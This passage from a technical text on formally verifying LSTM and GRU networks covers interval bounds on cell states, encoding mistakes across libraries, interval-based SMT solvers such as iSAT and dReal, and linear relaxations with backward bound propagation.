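The update equations directly imply two bounds. Every component of h lies strictly between −1 and 1, and if the initial cell state is zero, |cₜ| < t. If the initial cell state can have magnitude up to C, the second bound becomes |cₜ| < C + t.

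Bonassi and colleagues state that the "cell state" of an LSTM lies between −1 and 1, which is true in their paper because they swap the usual names and call h the cell state. If an engineer mistakenly applies this range to c in the one-unit example, tanh(c) cannot exceed 0.762 and h cannot exceed 0.557. The solver then returns "safe" at every horizon, although the input (1, 1) breaks the specification. A range that is too narrow can produce a false proof because it excludes real runs, while an overly wide range only slows the solver.

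The weights give a tighter limit on the cell state than the general rule, which allows a magnitude of up to t after t steps. When inputs lie between −1 and 1, no pre-activation can exceed the sum of the absolute weights and bias in its row. Bonassi and colleagues use the sigmoid of the largest such sum as an upper limit on a gate. In the example, the forget gate is 0.881, the input gate is at most 0.881 and the candidate is at most tanh(2) ≈ 0.964, so each step adds at most 0.849 to what the forget gate keeps. This limits the cell state to 1.60 after two steps and 5.1 after ten, compared with 2 and 10 under the general rule.

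Computing the ranges forward through the lines of the encoding gives still tighter bounds. Mohammadinejad, Paulsen and colleagues (2020) set out the rules of this interval arithmetic in *DIFFRNN*. The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends. The sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent always increase, so their values at the two ends of an interval are the ends of the new one. The product of two intervals runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints. In the example, this gives a range of −1.376 to 1.376 for the second cell state.

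The upper end is exact, but the lower end is far too low. The hidden state at step 2 can fall only to −0.181, whereas the interval calculation allows −0.643 because it combines the largest input gate, which occurs at x = 1, with the smallest candidate, which occurs at x = −1. Mohammadinejad and colleagues show the same loss of precision with 5x − 4x, for x between −1 and 1. Interval subtraction gives −9 to 9, although the expression equals x.

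These ranges follow from the equations, so adding them to an exact encoding removes no solutions. A program that computes them in floating-point arithmetic should round each lower end down and each upper end up, since rounding the other way could exclude a real run. For the one-unit network at horizon 1, the ranges are enough to answer the question without a solver, because the upper end for $h_1$ is 0.428.

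### Stacked layers, output layers and GRUs

In a stacked LSTM, each layer has its own weights and pair of state vectors. According to *LSTM*, the layer's documentation in the neural-network library PyTorch, the second layer reads the first layer's hidden state at the same time step. The encoding therefore repeats the 13 lines for each layer and replaces $x_t$ with the hidden state from the layer below. Two layers of 32 units over ten steps give 8,320 variables. Bonassi and colleagues point out that the hidden state from the layer below satisfies the same −1 to 1 limits as a scaled input, so the same range calculation applies. During training, PyTorch can also randomly set some of the values passed between layers to zero (dropout). The encoding should leave out dropout if the deployed network runs without it.

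A final linear layer adds $y_t=Vh_t+d$, one linear equation per output. The encoding needs these equations only at steps whose outputs appear in the specification. For a classifier that reads the whole sequence, this is only the last step.

Some library options change the update equations. PyTorch can multiply the hidden state by another matrix (a "projection"), after which its components may exceed 1. ONNX is a file format for moving networks between libraries, and its definition of the layer, *LSTM*, allows "peepholes", which give the gates the cell state as an extra input. The input and forget gates use $c_{t-1}$, while the output gate uses the new $c_t$, so its equation must come after the cell update. The definition also allows replacements for the standard functions, including a "hard" sigmoid made of three straight pieces, which a mixed-integer linear program can encode exactly.

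The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a relative of the LSTM that carries only one vector, h. PyTorch's *GRU* defines a step as

$$\begin{aligned}
r_t&=\sigma(W_rx_t+U_rh_{t-1}+b_r),\qquad z_t=\sigma(W_zx_t+U_zh_{t-1}+b_z),\\
n_t&=\tanh\bigl(W_nx_t+b_n+r_t\odot(U_nh_{t-1}+b'_n)\bigr),\\
h_t&=(1-z_t)\odot n_t+z_t\odot h_{t-1}.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $r$ is the reset gate, $z$ the update gate and $n_t$ the candidate. Writing the last line as $n_t+z_t\odot(h_{t-1}-n_t)$ removes one product, so each unit needs three one-variable nonlinear functions and two products per step, compared with five and three for an LSTM. The new state is a weighted average of the old state and a number between −1 and 1. If the state starts at zero, it therefore stays between −1 and 1, so its range doesn't keep growing like that of the LSTM's cell state.

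### Mistakes in the encoding and how to catch them

A solver cannot detect that the equations describe the wrong network. The basic test for this error is to fix the inputs and the initial state to known values, leave out the negated specification, and compare the solver's values of c and h at every step with those of the real network. An exact encoding has only one solution in this case, so any difference beyond rounding is a bug. If the solver finds no solution, the range allowed for some variable is probably too narrow.

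The test needs at least two steps or a nonzero initial state. From a zero start, the forget gate and the recurrent weights U have no effect on the first step, because the forget gate multiplies $c_0=0$ and U multiplies $h_0=0$. A one-step test would therefore pass even if all of these were wrong.

**Gate order.** Libraries store the weights of the four gates as blocks of one large matrix, but the order varies. The table draws on the documentation of PyTorch and ONNX, the source code of Keras, ABBYY's guide to its NeoML library, and a forum thread about Deeplearning4j, *Imported Keras LSTM layer mismatch*.

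| Library | Order of the blocks |
| --- | --- |
| PyTorch | input, forget, candidate, output |
| Keras | input, forget, candidate, output |
| ONNX | input, output, forget, candidate |
| NeoML | candidate, forget, input, output |
| Deeplearning4j | candidate, forget, output, input |

All blocks have the same shape, so reading them in the wrong order causes no error message, and a poorly chosen test input can also miss the mistake. If the input and forget gates of the one-unit network are swapped, the output at x = (1, 1) is still 0.643, because both gates equal σ(2) there. At x = (−1, 1), the correct network gives 0.374 and the swapped one gives −0.099. Replaying the counterexample would therefore not have exposed the swap, so it is better to test with varied or random inputs.

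Keras stores its weight matrices transposed relative to PyTorch. Each recurrent block is square, so forgetting to transpose it causes no error message and, in a network with one unit, has no effect.

PyTorch and ONNX keep two bias vectors per gate and add them, while Keras keeps one. In the forum thread *Differences of LSTM in Pytorch and Keras*, a user moving a 64-unit LSTM from Keras to PyTorch found that all outputs matched until the LSTM layer, where they diverged. The user had copied the single Keras bias into both PyTorch vectors, which doubled it. The thread's fix is to set one of the two vectors to zero.

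The opposite mistake, reading only one of the two bias vectors, can hide a violation. Suppose PyTorch stores the biases of the one-unit network as 1 + 1 for the forget gate and 0.5 + 0.5 for the output gate. An encoding that uses only the first term of each sum has a largest output of 0.530 at step 2, so the solver wrongly returns "safe" at horizon 2.

PyTorch and ONNX start from a zero state unless the caller supplies another. Keras' *LSTM* describes a "stateful" option that uses the last state of one batch as the initial state of the next. If the deployed network works this way, an encoding that starts from zero describes only its first batch. In the example, one more input of 1 after the sequence (1, 1) gives an output of 0.706, so the horizon-1 proof fails if the network isn't reset. Running the same test sequence twice in a row reveals the problem, because the second outputs differ from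 the first.

If a specification gives limits in physical units but the network uses normalized data, the encoding must include the conversion between them. Bonassi and colleagues, for example, normalized their data with the mean and the maximum deviation of the whole dataset, so the encoding needs x = (raw value − mean)/(maximum deviation) for the input and the reverse conversion for the output. Preprocessing can also involve much more than rescaling. Ryou and colleagues verify speech classifiers against small changes in the raw sound signal, which passes through a matrix multiplication, a squaring, another matrix multiplication and a logarithm before it reaches the LSTM. The squaring and the logarithm add further nonlinear constraints. A test will catch a missing conversion if it feeds raw data to the complete deployed program, but not if it starts from already scaled data.

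Data layout can also differ between libraries. According to ABBYY, Keras puts the batch dimension first and NeoML puts the time dimension first. NeoML also processes the padding at the end of short sequences, which Keras can skip. An encoding of a padded sequence has to include the padding steps if the deployed library runs them.

**Variants of the equations.** The original GRU applies the reset gate to the old hidden state before multiplying by the weight matrix. PyTorch applies it afterwards for efficiency, so the same weights define two different networks. Using the wrong variant can change the output only slightly. In *Copy weights from PyTorch GRU layer to TensorFlow*, a user reordered the gates for TensorFlow but still got 0.430 from one layer and 0.448 from the other on the same input. A difference of about 0.02 might be mistaken for rounding error on a plot, but it is far too large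 to come from 32-bit arithmetic. When comparing outputs, a tolerance of around 10⁻⁵ is a sensible starting point for small networks and short sequences.

If the encoding uses relaxations, the comparison has to change because fixed inputs no longer determine a single solution. The engineer can instead run the network, insert all of its intermediate values into the constraints, and check that every constraint holds within rounding error. This needs no solver, so it can cover many thousands of sequences, including ones with inputs at the ends of their ranges. A single violation larger than rounding error shows that the encoding excludes a real run, so its "safe" verdicts can't be trusted.

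## Keeping the gates exact: SMT solvers that reason with intervals

The unrolled encoding has eight nonlinear equations per unit and step, and most SMT solvers handle only linear arithmetic well. One option is to enclose the nonlinear terms between linear bounds, as Lin and colleagues do for the gate products. The solvers iSAT and dReal instead keep the functions exact and simplify the sets of values. They store an interval for each variable, such as "the forget gate lies between 0.2 and 0.7", and these intervals form a box. The solver shrinks and divides boxes until it has ruled out all of them, which proves that no violating run exists, or until it reaches a box too small to be worth dividing.

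### One operation per constraint

*Efficient Solving of Large Non-linear Arithmetic Constraint Systems with Complex Boolean Structure* (2007), by Fränzle, Herde and colleagues, describes the iSAT method. iSAT runs a single search in which the SAT part controls the arithmetic directly, instead of pairing a SAT engine with a separate arithmetic engine. The techniques that made SAT solvers fast therefore also work on statements about numbers, such as x ≤ 0.

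Before the search, iSAT breaks the formula into simple bounds, such as x < 1, and "primitive constraints" with one operation each, such as q = i·g. Most lines of the LSTM encoding already have this form, but a weighted sum over a row of 35 weights becomes a long series of multiplications and additions. The sigmoid must also be rewritten, because iSAT supports the exponential function but not division. *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT* (Grundt, Jurj and colleagues, 2022) therefore writes z = σ(x) as 1 = z·(1 + exp(−x)), which contains a negation, an exponential, an addition and a multiplication.

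They also found that iSAT's preparation time grew exponentially with the number of terms in a sum, because the program nested the additions lopsidedly. Balanced nesting made preparation much faster and, to their surprise, also shortened solving time. Sums of more than 4,096 terms still used up 16 gigabytes of memory. An LSTM row has only n + m weights and a bias, so small networks stay well below that limit.

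### Forward narrowing and the lost correlation

Forward narrowing is the interval arithmetic from the previous section, which uses the ranges of the inputs to compute ranges for everything that depends on them. At step 1, the one-unit network has i = σ(2x), g = tanh(x), c = i·g and h = σ(1)·tanh(c), with x between −1 and 1. Suppose the specification is now a lower limit, h ≥ −0.3.

| Variable | x in [−1, 1] | x in [−1, 0] | x in [0, 1] |
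| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| i | [0.119, 0.881] | [0.119, 0.5] | [0.5, 0.881] |
| g | [−0.762, 0.762] | [−0.762, 0] | [0, 0.762] |
| c = i·g | [−0.671, 0.671] | [−0.381, 0] | [0, 0.671] |
| h | [−0.428, 0.428] | [−0.266, 0] | [0, 0.428] |

The first column of ranges does not prove the specification because it allows h to fall to −0.428. As in the earlier range calculation, that value combines the largest i with the smallest g, although no single x produces both. Such combinations appear because intervals bound each variable separately and do not capture how the variables change together.

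The true minimum is much higher. Since σ(2x) = (1 + tanh x)/2, the cell state equals t(1 + t)/2 with t = tanh x. This expression is smallest at t = −1/2, where it equals −1/8. The hidden state therefore never falls below about −0.091, and the specification holds by a wide margin.

Splitting the range of x once, at zero, is enough to prove it. On the left half, the input gate i cannot exceed 0.5, so h is at least −0.266. On the right half, h cannot be negative. Splitting the left half again at −0.5 raises the lower bound to −0.166. Smaller pieces give tighter bounds because the solver can only combine values of i and g that come from nearby values of x.

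Splitting takes much more computation when there are many inputs. A network with three inputs and ten steps has 30 input values, and halving each range once produces 2³⁰ boxes, or about a billion.

### Narrowing backwards from the violation

iSAT also uses each constraint in reverse. If q = i·g and the solver knows the ranges of q and g, it can narrow i. This matters because the formula contains the negated specification, here h < −0.3, and its consequences run back through the network to the input. Starting from the ranges for x in [−1, 1], they are as follows.

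| Constraint | What it implies |
| --- | --- |
| h = σ(1)·r | r < −0.410 |
| r = tanh(c) | c < −0.436 |
| c = i·g, with g ≥ −0.762 | i > 0.572 |
| c = i·g, with i ≤ 0.881 | g < −0.495 |
| i = σ(2x) | x > 0.146 |
| g = tanh(x) | x < −0.542 |

No x satisfies the last two lines, so the solver shows without splitting that the formula is unsatisfiable, and the specification holds. Forward narrowing lost the connection between i and g, but backward narrowing recovers it here because both constraints restrict x.

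The tighter limit h ≥ −0.1 also holds, but proving it takes more work. One backward pass leaves a range of possible values for x, so the solver has to feed that range forward and narrow it again. It reaches a contradiction after about five rounds.

Backward narrowing is also weaker where a gate is close to 0 or 1. If a forget gate lies between 0.999 and 1, its pre-activation must be at least 6.9 but has no upper bound. In an unrolled network this happens repeatedly, because a condition on the last output has to pass back through many gates before it restricts the first input.

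### Splits, conflicts and rounding

Narrowing can go on for a very long time while barely shrinking the intervals. For example, the constraints y = x and y = x + 0.001, with both variables between 0 and 1, have no common solution. The second constraint raises the lower end of y to 0.001, the first then raises the lower end of x to 0.001, the second raises y to 0.002, and so on for about a thousand rounds. iSAT therefore discards a new bound if it improves on the old one by less than a set amount, the "minimum progress". When no constraint can narrow the box by at least that much, the solver splits the interval of some variable and continues with one part.

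If an interval becomes empty, iSAT traces which bounds caused the contradiction and adds a clause that excludes this combination. Suppose the check covers two steps and the solver has already split the range of x₂ when it finds the contradiction in the table above. No line of the table involves x₂, so the new clause excludes h₁ < −0.3 for every value of x₂. Without the clause, the solver would repeat the argument for each piece of the x₂ range.

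iSAT rounds every interval outwards, in both directions of narrowing, so rounding never removes a real run and the solver is sound.

### Boxes that may or may not hold a solution

iSAT does not split an interval narrower than a set width. If it reaches a box in which every interval is that narrow and narrowing finds no contradiction, it stops and returns the box as a "candidate solution". Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, explain what this answer guarantees. Each primitive constraint has a solution somewhere in the box, but there may be no single point that satisfies all of them.

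The constraints y = x and y = x + 0.001 can produce such a box. With a minimum width of 0.01, the solver may end up with both variables between 0.50 and 0.51. The point (0.505, 0.505) satisfies the first constraint and (0.505, 0.506) satisfies the second, but no point satisfies both. A smaller minimum width and a smaller minimum progress would let the solver find the contradiction, but it would have to do more work.

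A candidate box shows where a safety violation might occur, but it is neither a proof of safety nor a counterexample. An engineer may be able to confirm a violation by running the real network on an input from the box.

dReal gives its inconclusive answer a more precise meaning. The theory comes from Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*. They first rewrite the formula so that every basic statement is an equation f = 0, turning inequalities into equations with an extra variable. The user chooses a small positive number δ, and the "δ-weakening" of the formula replaces each f = 0 with |f| ≤ δ. A δ-complete solver returns one of two answers:

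- **unsat:** the original formula has no solution.
- **δ-sat:** the weakened formula has a solution.

A formula can have no solution while its δ-weakened version has one, and the solver may then return either "unsat" or "δ-sat". For example, y = x and y = x + 0.001 cannot both hold, but the weakened formula has a solution whenever δ is at least 0.0005. With δ = 0.0001, the solver must return "unsat".

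No general algorithm can decide exact satisfiability for formulas that contain the sine function, and for the exponential function the question is tied to Tarski's open problem. Gao and colleagues prove that the weakened question is decidable for a wide range of functions, including those in an LSTM, as long as every variable has a bounded range. The encoding already provides these bounds.

Their proof uses a grid of points over the box. Because the functions are continuous, the grid can be made fine enough that every point in the box has a nearby grid point where each function's value differs by less than δ/4. The algorithm computes each function at each grid point with an error below δ/8 and tests whether the functions required to be zero all come within δ/2 of it. If they do at some grid point, their exact values there are below 5δ/8 in magnitude, so the weakened formula has a solution.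 Otherwise, at least one of them is 3δ/8 or more from zero at each grid point. At every point in the box, at least one is therefore more than δ/8 from zero, so the original formula has no solution.

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables, so practical solvers narrow and split boxes instead. Gao and colleagues show that this method is δ-complete, for a small enough final box, if and only if the narrowing rule never enlarges a box, discards a real solution, or leaves a box that interval arithmetic can rule out. They illustrate the last condition with x² + 1 = 0 for x between −1 and 1. A rule that violates it could narrow the range to the single point x = 1, which the solver would report as a near-solution even though x² + 1 equals 2 there.

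In bounded model checking, "unsat" keeps its usual meaning, while "δ-sat" means that some change of at most δ in the equations would make the system unsafe. Gao and colleagues argue that a system so close to failure can hardly count as safe in practice. This argument is convincing for a physical system whose parameters the engineer knows only roughly, but less so for an LSTM, because the weights are known exactly and the software computes the equations to within rounding error.

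The tolerance also applies to each line of the encoding separately. In the one-unit network, the largest hidden state at step 1 is 0.4280, so the specification h ≤ 0.429 holds by about 0.001. Errors of δ in every line can add up to close a gap of six or seven times δ. With δ = 0.001, the solver may therefore return "δ-sat" for a safe network, while with δ = 0.0001 it must return "unsat". Each further step adds lines that can be off by δ, so a tolerance that suits a short horizon may be too loose for a long one.

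### iSAT on a feed-forward controller

*Verification of LSTM Neural Networks with Non-linear Activation Functions* uses iSAT on LSTMs and shows that interval-based solving can be applied to these networks without replacing the gates with linear pieces. Moradkhani's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Verification of Neural Networks Containing Non-Linear Activation Functions*, covers the wider class of networks with curved activation functions and names the networks' size, nonlinearity and non-convexity as the main difficulties for existing SMT and MILP methods. Experiments on feed-forward sigmoid networks give some indication of how large an LSTM and how long a horizon iSAT can handle.

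Scheibler and colleagues checked a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. The controller is a feed-forward sigmoid network with two hidden layers. At each step it reads the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, and it returns a force. The loop is closed, so the formula also has to describe the physics. Each step covers 20 milliseconds, which the simulation divides into ten smaller steps. Simulating the physics alone produced more than 400 constraints per 20-millisecond step.

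They added five dedicated routines to iSAT3, the third implementation of iSAT, and compared this version with the plain encoding. Four of the routines compute the next state of the cart and pole, and the fifth computes the network's force. The solving times for a simple property, with a limit of 900 seconds and 8 gigabytes of memory, were as follows.

| Steps | Plain encoding | Dedicated routines | Precision with routines |
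| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.1 s | 0.34 s | standard |
| 2 | 95 s | 0.36 s | standard |
| 3 | 660 s | 0.40 s | standard |
| 4 | over 900 s | 0.43 s | standard |
| 100 | out of memory | 5.9 s | 128 bits |
| 500 | out of memory | 75 s | 1,024 bits |

The horizon grew from 60 milliseconds to ten seconds of simulated time. Scheibler and colleagues attribute the difference partly to iSAT3's minimum-progress rule. In the plain encoding, this rule makes the solver discard many small improvements to intermediate values, which leaves later intervals wider and forces more splits. Lowering the rule's threshold did not solve the problem, because the solver stores each new bound as a separate true/false variable and would have had to keep millions of them.

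The order of the calculations also matters. Suppose u = x + v and v = x², and the range of x changes. If the solver updates u before v, it has to update u again once v has changed. With hundreds of linked constraints, this repeated work takes up much of the solver's time. A dedicated routine avoids it by doing the calculations once, in the right order.

The routines also hide intermediate values from the solver, which needs only the four state values and the force at each step. For three steps, the routines reduced the number of solver variables from 187,804 in the plain encoding to 361.

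The extra precision compensates for outward rounding, which widens an interval slightly at each operation. Hundreds of steps with exponential functions magnify this widening until 64-bit numbers may be too coarse. But extra precision does not restore lost correlations. In the one-unit network, for example, the lower bound on i·g over the whole range of x is −0.671 at any precision.

The 500-step result holds only for the simple property, which concerns the states the system can reach from a given range of starting states. Checking it mostly takes forward calculation. A second property concerns whether the system can reach a particular set of states, so the solver has to reason backwards from outputs to inputs. For this property, the plain encoding timed out at three steps, while the dedicated routines took 1.7 seconds at ten steps, the longest horizon tested. Scheibler and colleagues conclude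 that the method handles only basic properties and rather short horizons, and they attribute the difficulty of working backwards to the nested exponentials.

An analogous routine for an LSTM would take ranges for $x_t$, $h_{t-1}$ and $c_{t-1}$ and return ranges for $h_t$ and $c_t$. With 32 units, the solver would handle 64 new state variables per step instead of 416, even before it breaks up the weighted sums. A well-designed routine could also treat the input gate and candidate together. For the one-unit network, it could use the formula t(1 + t)/2 to obtain the exact minimum of −0.125. In a larger network, the two pre-activations are different weighted sums of many variables, so the exact range of the product is harder to find. With such a routine, the solver could also no longer split on an individual gate.

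### A dedicated rule for the sigmoid

Grundt and colleagues tried a smaller change to iSAT that left the network's structure visible and added one narrowing rule for the sigmoid. The rule applies σ to the ends of the input range and the inverse of σ to the ends of the output range, and rounds outwards. This replaces the four operations in 1 = z·(1 + exp(−x)) with one.

The experiments compared the rule with the four-operation version and with a rough approximation that covers the curve with boxes of width 0.5. They used 16 feed-forward sigmoid networks with 24 to 500 hidden neurons, which are used to advise a train on whether to make an emergency stop. Each network was tested on four tasks, with a limit of four hours per run.

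| Treatment of the sigmoid | Runs finished, out of 64 | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dedicated rule | 36 | 4.9 days |
| Four basic operations | 32 | 5.7 days |
| Boxes around the curve | 26 | 7.1 days |

The boxes usually made solving slower, although they were meant to make the problem easier. They replace each sigmoid with more than 30 cases, and Grundt and colleagues suspect that working through these cases takes more time than the simpler arithmetic saves. The boxes also gave weaker answers in one of the four tasks, where they proved the property for none of the networks, while both exact versions proved it for two.

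A harder test checked whether each network always advises braking when the trains are already closer than the safety distance. With the dedicated rule, the solver finished on eight of the 16 networks and proved six of them safe, compared with four finished and two proved safe using the four-operation version. But on networks that recognize handwritten digits, the rule made no real difference, with 119 of 360 problems solved compared with 118 for the four-operation version. Grundt and colleagues recommend writing a dedicated rule only for functions that occur often enough. In an LSTM, three of the five curved functions per unit and step are sigmoids, so a dedicated rule is easier to justify than in most networks.

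The largest train networks that iSAT proved safe in the harder test had 200 sigmoids. An LSTM with four units over ten steps has 200 sigmoids and tanhs in total, plus 120 products of variables, which the train networks don't have. This comparison is crude because the difficulty also depends on the weights and the specification, but it suggests starting with very small LSTMs.

### General-purpose solvers

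An engineer might prefer a widely used SMT solver to a specialized one. In *Leveraging Satisfiability Modulo Theory Solvers for Verification of Neural Networks*, Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina (2023) tested four widely used solvers (MathSAT, cvc5, Z3 and Yices2) with their default settings. The feed-forward networks had 16 to 64 hidden neurons and estimated two temperatures and the torque of an electric motor. For each query, the solver checked whether a small change in the inputs could change an output by at least a given amount.

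With ReLU networks, the best solver answered 29 of 30 queries within an hour. Only MathSAT and cvc5 accept the exponential function, which the sigmoid and tanh networks require. MathSAT answered seven of the 30 sigmoid queries and none of the 30 tanh queries, and cvc5 answered none of either. For a network with 32 hidden neurons and the smallest input change, MathSAT took 0.045 seconds with ReLUs and 1,475 seconds with sigmoids. The two networks have different weights, but a gap of more than 30,000 times is too large to attribute to the weights alone.

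All seven sigmoid answers were proofs of safety under the looser output limit of 1. Under the tighter limit of 0.1, the solvers found a violation in all 15 ReLU queries, often in less than a second, but MathSAT and cvc5 settled none of the corresponding sigmoid queries. If the sigmoid networks also violate that limit, the solvers' main weakness here was finding violating inputs. It therefore makes sense to try sampled inputs before starting a long SMT search.

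## Enclosing the gates between linear bounds

Interval solvers keep the gates exact, but the search can become very long. The alternative is to relax each nonlinear equation into linear inequalities, which linear programming can solve quickly even with thousands of variables. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that such a relaxation may add "fake activations" but "must never exclude a true activation".

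For the LSTM with 32 units and ten steps, two lines around each curve and four planes around each product give 7,040 linear inequalities.

### Lines around a sigmoid or a hyperbolic tangent

The sigmoid and tanh functions both bend upward to the left of zero and downward to the right, so the lines that bound them over a range [l, u] depend on where the range lies. If it lies to the left of zero, the chord joining the two ends of the curve is an upper bound, and any tangent, which touches the curve at one point with the same slope, is a lower bound. To the right of zero, the chord is the lower bound and the tangents are upper bounds.

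| Range of the pre-activation | Lower line | Upper line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| u ≤ 0 | a tangent | the chord |
| l ≥ 0 | the chord | a tangent |
| l < 0 < u | the line through the upper end that touches the curve left of zero | the line through the lower end that touches the curve right of zero |

In the last row, the touching point may fall outside the range, and the chord is then the correct bound. For the upper line, the touching point d solves

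$$\frac{\sigma(d)-\sigma(l)}{d-l}=\sigma'(d)$$

and the same equation holds with tanh in place of σ. It has no closed-form solution, so a program has to approximate d. A tangent slightly too close to zero would cut through the curve near l, while one slightly too far from zero stays above it, so d should be rounded away from zero.

In the one-unit network at step 1, the candidate is tanh(x) with x between −1 and 1. The upper line touches the curve at d ≈ 0.458 and has slope 0.816. By symmetry, the lower line has the same slope. The input gate σ(2x) equals (1 + tanh x)/2, so its lines follow directly:

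$$0.816x-0.055\le g\le 0.816x+0.055,\qquad 0.408x+0.472\le i\le 0.408x+0.528$$

At any given x, these lines confine g to a band 0.11 wide, whereas its interval is 1.52 wide. They also capture how i and g rise and fall together, which interval arithmetic does not.

### Four planes around a product

The McCormick inequalities are the standard bounds for a product w = uv, where u lies between $u_L$ and $u_U$ and v lies between $v_L$ and $v_U$. Each comes from multiplying two nonnegative quantities.

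| Starting point | Resulting bound |
| --- | --- |
| $(u-u_L)(v-v_L)\ge 0$ | $w\ge u_Lv+v_Lu-u_Lv_L$ |
| $(u_U-u)(v_U-v)\ge 0$ | $w\ge u_Uv+v_Uu-u_Uv_U$ |
| $(u_U-u)(v-v_L)\ge 0$ | $w\le u_Uv+v_Lu-u_Uv_L$ |
| $(u-u_L)(v_U-v)\ge 0$ | $w\le u_Lv+v_Uu-u_Lv_U$ |

*Constrained Pricing under Finite Mixtures of Logit* (2026) uses these inequalities to set prices. It notes that they give the tightest convex relaxation of a product over a box and converge to the exact product as the box shrinks.

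Each bound differs from the true product by the expression it was derived from, which is $(u-u_L)(v-v_L)$ for the bound in the top row. At the centre of the box, each factor is half a width, so the gap is a quarter of the product of the widths. The gap is largest there, since the largest errors occur where two upper or two lower planes meet, as *Two-Stage Dual Dynamic Programming with Application to Nonlinear Hydro Scheduling* (2019) shows. For i·g in the one-unit network, the widths are 0.762 and 1.523, so the gap is 0.290. At i = 0.5 and g = 0, the true product is 0, but the relaxation allows anything from −0.290 to 0.290.

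A linear program can combine the planes with the lines around i and g. The smallest cell state it finds is −0.318, at x = 0. Of this, 0.290 comes from the product and the rest from the lines. Interval arithmetic gave −0.671, and the true minimum is −0.125. A cell state of at least −0.318 keeps the hidden state above −0.225. This relaxation therefore proves the earlier specification h ≥ −0.3 without splitting the input range, which forward interval narrowing could not do.

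### Bounding a gate product as one surface

The calculation above loses precision twice, once at the curves and again at the product. One can instead treat σ(a)·tanh(b) as a surface over the two pre-activations and fit one plane below it and one above. For the ranges at step 1, with a between −2 and 2 and b between −1 and 1, a valid lower plane is

$$\sigma(a)\tanh(b)\ge 0.19b-0.095a-0.293$$

Since a = 2x and b = x here, the terms in x cancel and the cell state is at least −0.293. This single plane gives a tighter bound than all the lines and McCormick planes combined.

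It is also close to the best possible for this box. The point a = b = 0 lies halfway between the corners (2, −1) and (−2, 1), where the surface has heights −0.671 and 0.091. A plane that stays below the surface at both corners can be no higher at the halfway point than the average of these heights, −0.290. A gap to the true minimum remains because the plane has to stay below the surface over the whole box, even though the network only produces pairs with a = 2b. Splitting the box reduces this gap.

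Using two planes for each of the three gate products per unit and step reduces the number of inequalities from 7,040 to 1,920 for the network with 32 units and ten steps. The planes are hard to find because the best ones have no closed-form formula and depend on ranges that differ for each unit, step and input set.

### Carrying the bounds back through time

Once every gate product has its planes, a program can bound the output without a general linear-programming solver. It writes the output as a linear expression in the last hidden state and substitutes backwards until only the inputs and the initial state remain. For an upper bound, each step t of the LSTM takes three substitutions:

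1. Replace each component of $h_t$ with a plane in the output gate's pre-activation and $c_t$. If the component has a positive coefficient, use its upper plane; if negative, its lower plane.
2. Replace each component of $c_t$ with the planes for its two products, choosing by the sign of its coefficient in the same way.
3. Replace the four pre-activations with their exact formulas in $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$.

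The result is linear in $x_t$, $h_{t-1}$ and $c_{t-1}$, so the same substitutions apply to step $t-1$. A lower bound uses the opposite choice of planes.

At the end, the program has a linear function w·x + b of all the inputs, where b includes the contribution of a fixed initial state. Its maximum over a box is found coordinate by coordinate. An input with a positive weight takes its upper end, and one with a negative weight takes its lower end:

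$$\max_{l\le x\le u}(w\cdot x+b)=b+\sum_j\bigl(\max(w_j,0)\,u_j+\min(w_j,0)\,l_j\bigr)$$

Swapping $u_j$ and $l_j$ gives the minimum. For example, 2x₁ − 3x₂ with x₁ in [0, 1] and x₂ in [−1, 2] has a maximum of 2·1 − 3·(−1) = 5 and a minimum of 2·0 − 3·2 = −6. If the box consists of all inputs within ε of a recorded sequence x̂, the maximum is $w\cdot\hat x+b+\varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|$.

The one-unit network shows the procedure over two steps. Its forget gate is always 0.881, so $c_2=0.881c_1+\sigma(2x_2)\tanh(x_2+h_1)$. The bounds from step 1 put $h_1$ between −0.209 and 0.429, so the argument of the hyperbolic tangent lies between −1.209 and 1.429. A valid lower plane for the product over these ranges is 0.182b − 0.091a − 0.336, with a = 2x₂ and b = x₂ + h₁. Substituting it gives

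$$c_2\ge 0.881c_1+0.182h_1-0.336$$

The coefficient of $h_1$ is positive, so we bound $h_1$ below by a line. Over the range of $c_1$, the chord gives $h_1\ge 0.660c_1-0.015$. The bound becomes $c_2\ge 1.001c_1-0.339$, and the plane from step 1 gives $c_1\ge -0.293$. The cell state is therefore at least −0.632 and the hidden state at least −0.409, compared with −0.643 from interval arithmetic and a true minimum of −0.181. The inputs cancel here only because of how the planes were chosen. Normally each input keeps a nonzero coefficient, and we apply the coordinate rule to finish the calculation.

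Computing the planes requires ranges for every pre-activation and cell state. A program therefore works forward through the steps and, at each one, runs a backward pass to get the ranges for the next planes. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, describe this method for feed-forward networks. Their tool starts with interval bounds, which take little compute, and tightens them with backward passes from the intermediate layers. Its list of supported operations includes the sigmoid but not the hyperbolic tangent or the product of two variables, so it would have to be extended to handle an LSTM.

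Luna also adds the specification to the network as a final linear layer, so to check y₁ ≤ y₂ it bounds y₁ − y₂ in one pass. Lin and Hong instead bound each class score separately and require the lower bound of the correct class to exceed the upper bounds of the others. This is sound but can lose information about how the scores are related. For example, if the correct score is x + 1 and the other is x, with x between −1 and 1, the correct score's lower bound is 0 and the other's upper bound is 1, so the check fails even though the correct score is always exactly 1 higher.

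### Verifiers for LSTMs

Ko, Lyu and colleagues introduced this approach for LSTMs in *POPQORN* (2019). They bounded the gate products with planes, which they found by gradient descent, and substituted the bounds backward through time. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, they cut each image into a sequence of pieces and searched for the largest ε for which changing every input value by up to ε provably leaves the label unchanged.

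For an LSTM with 32 units and four steps, the average proven ε was 0.0202, while an attack found label changes at an average of 0.2546. The true threshold lies between the two, so POPQORN's bound could be too low by a factor of up to about 12. Proving the bounds for a thousand images took about four hours on a server with 16 graphics processors, and about a day for sequences of 14 steps.

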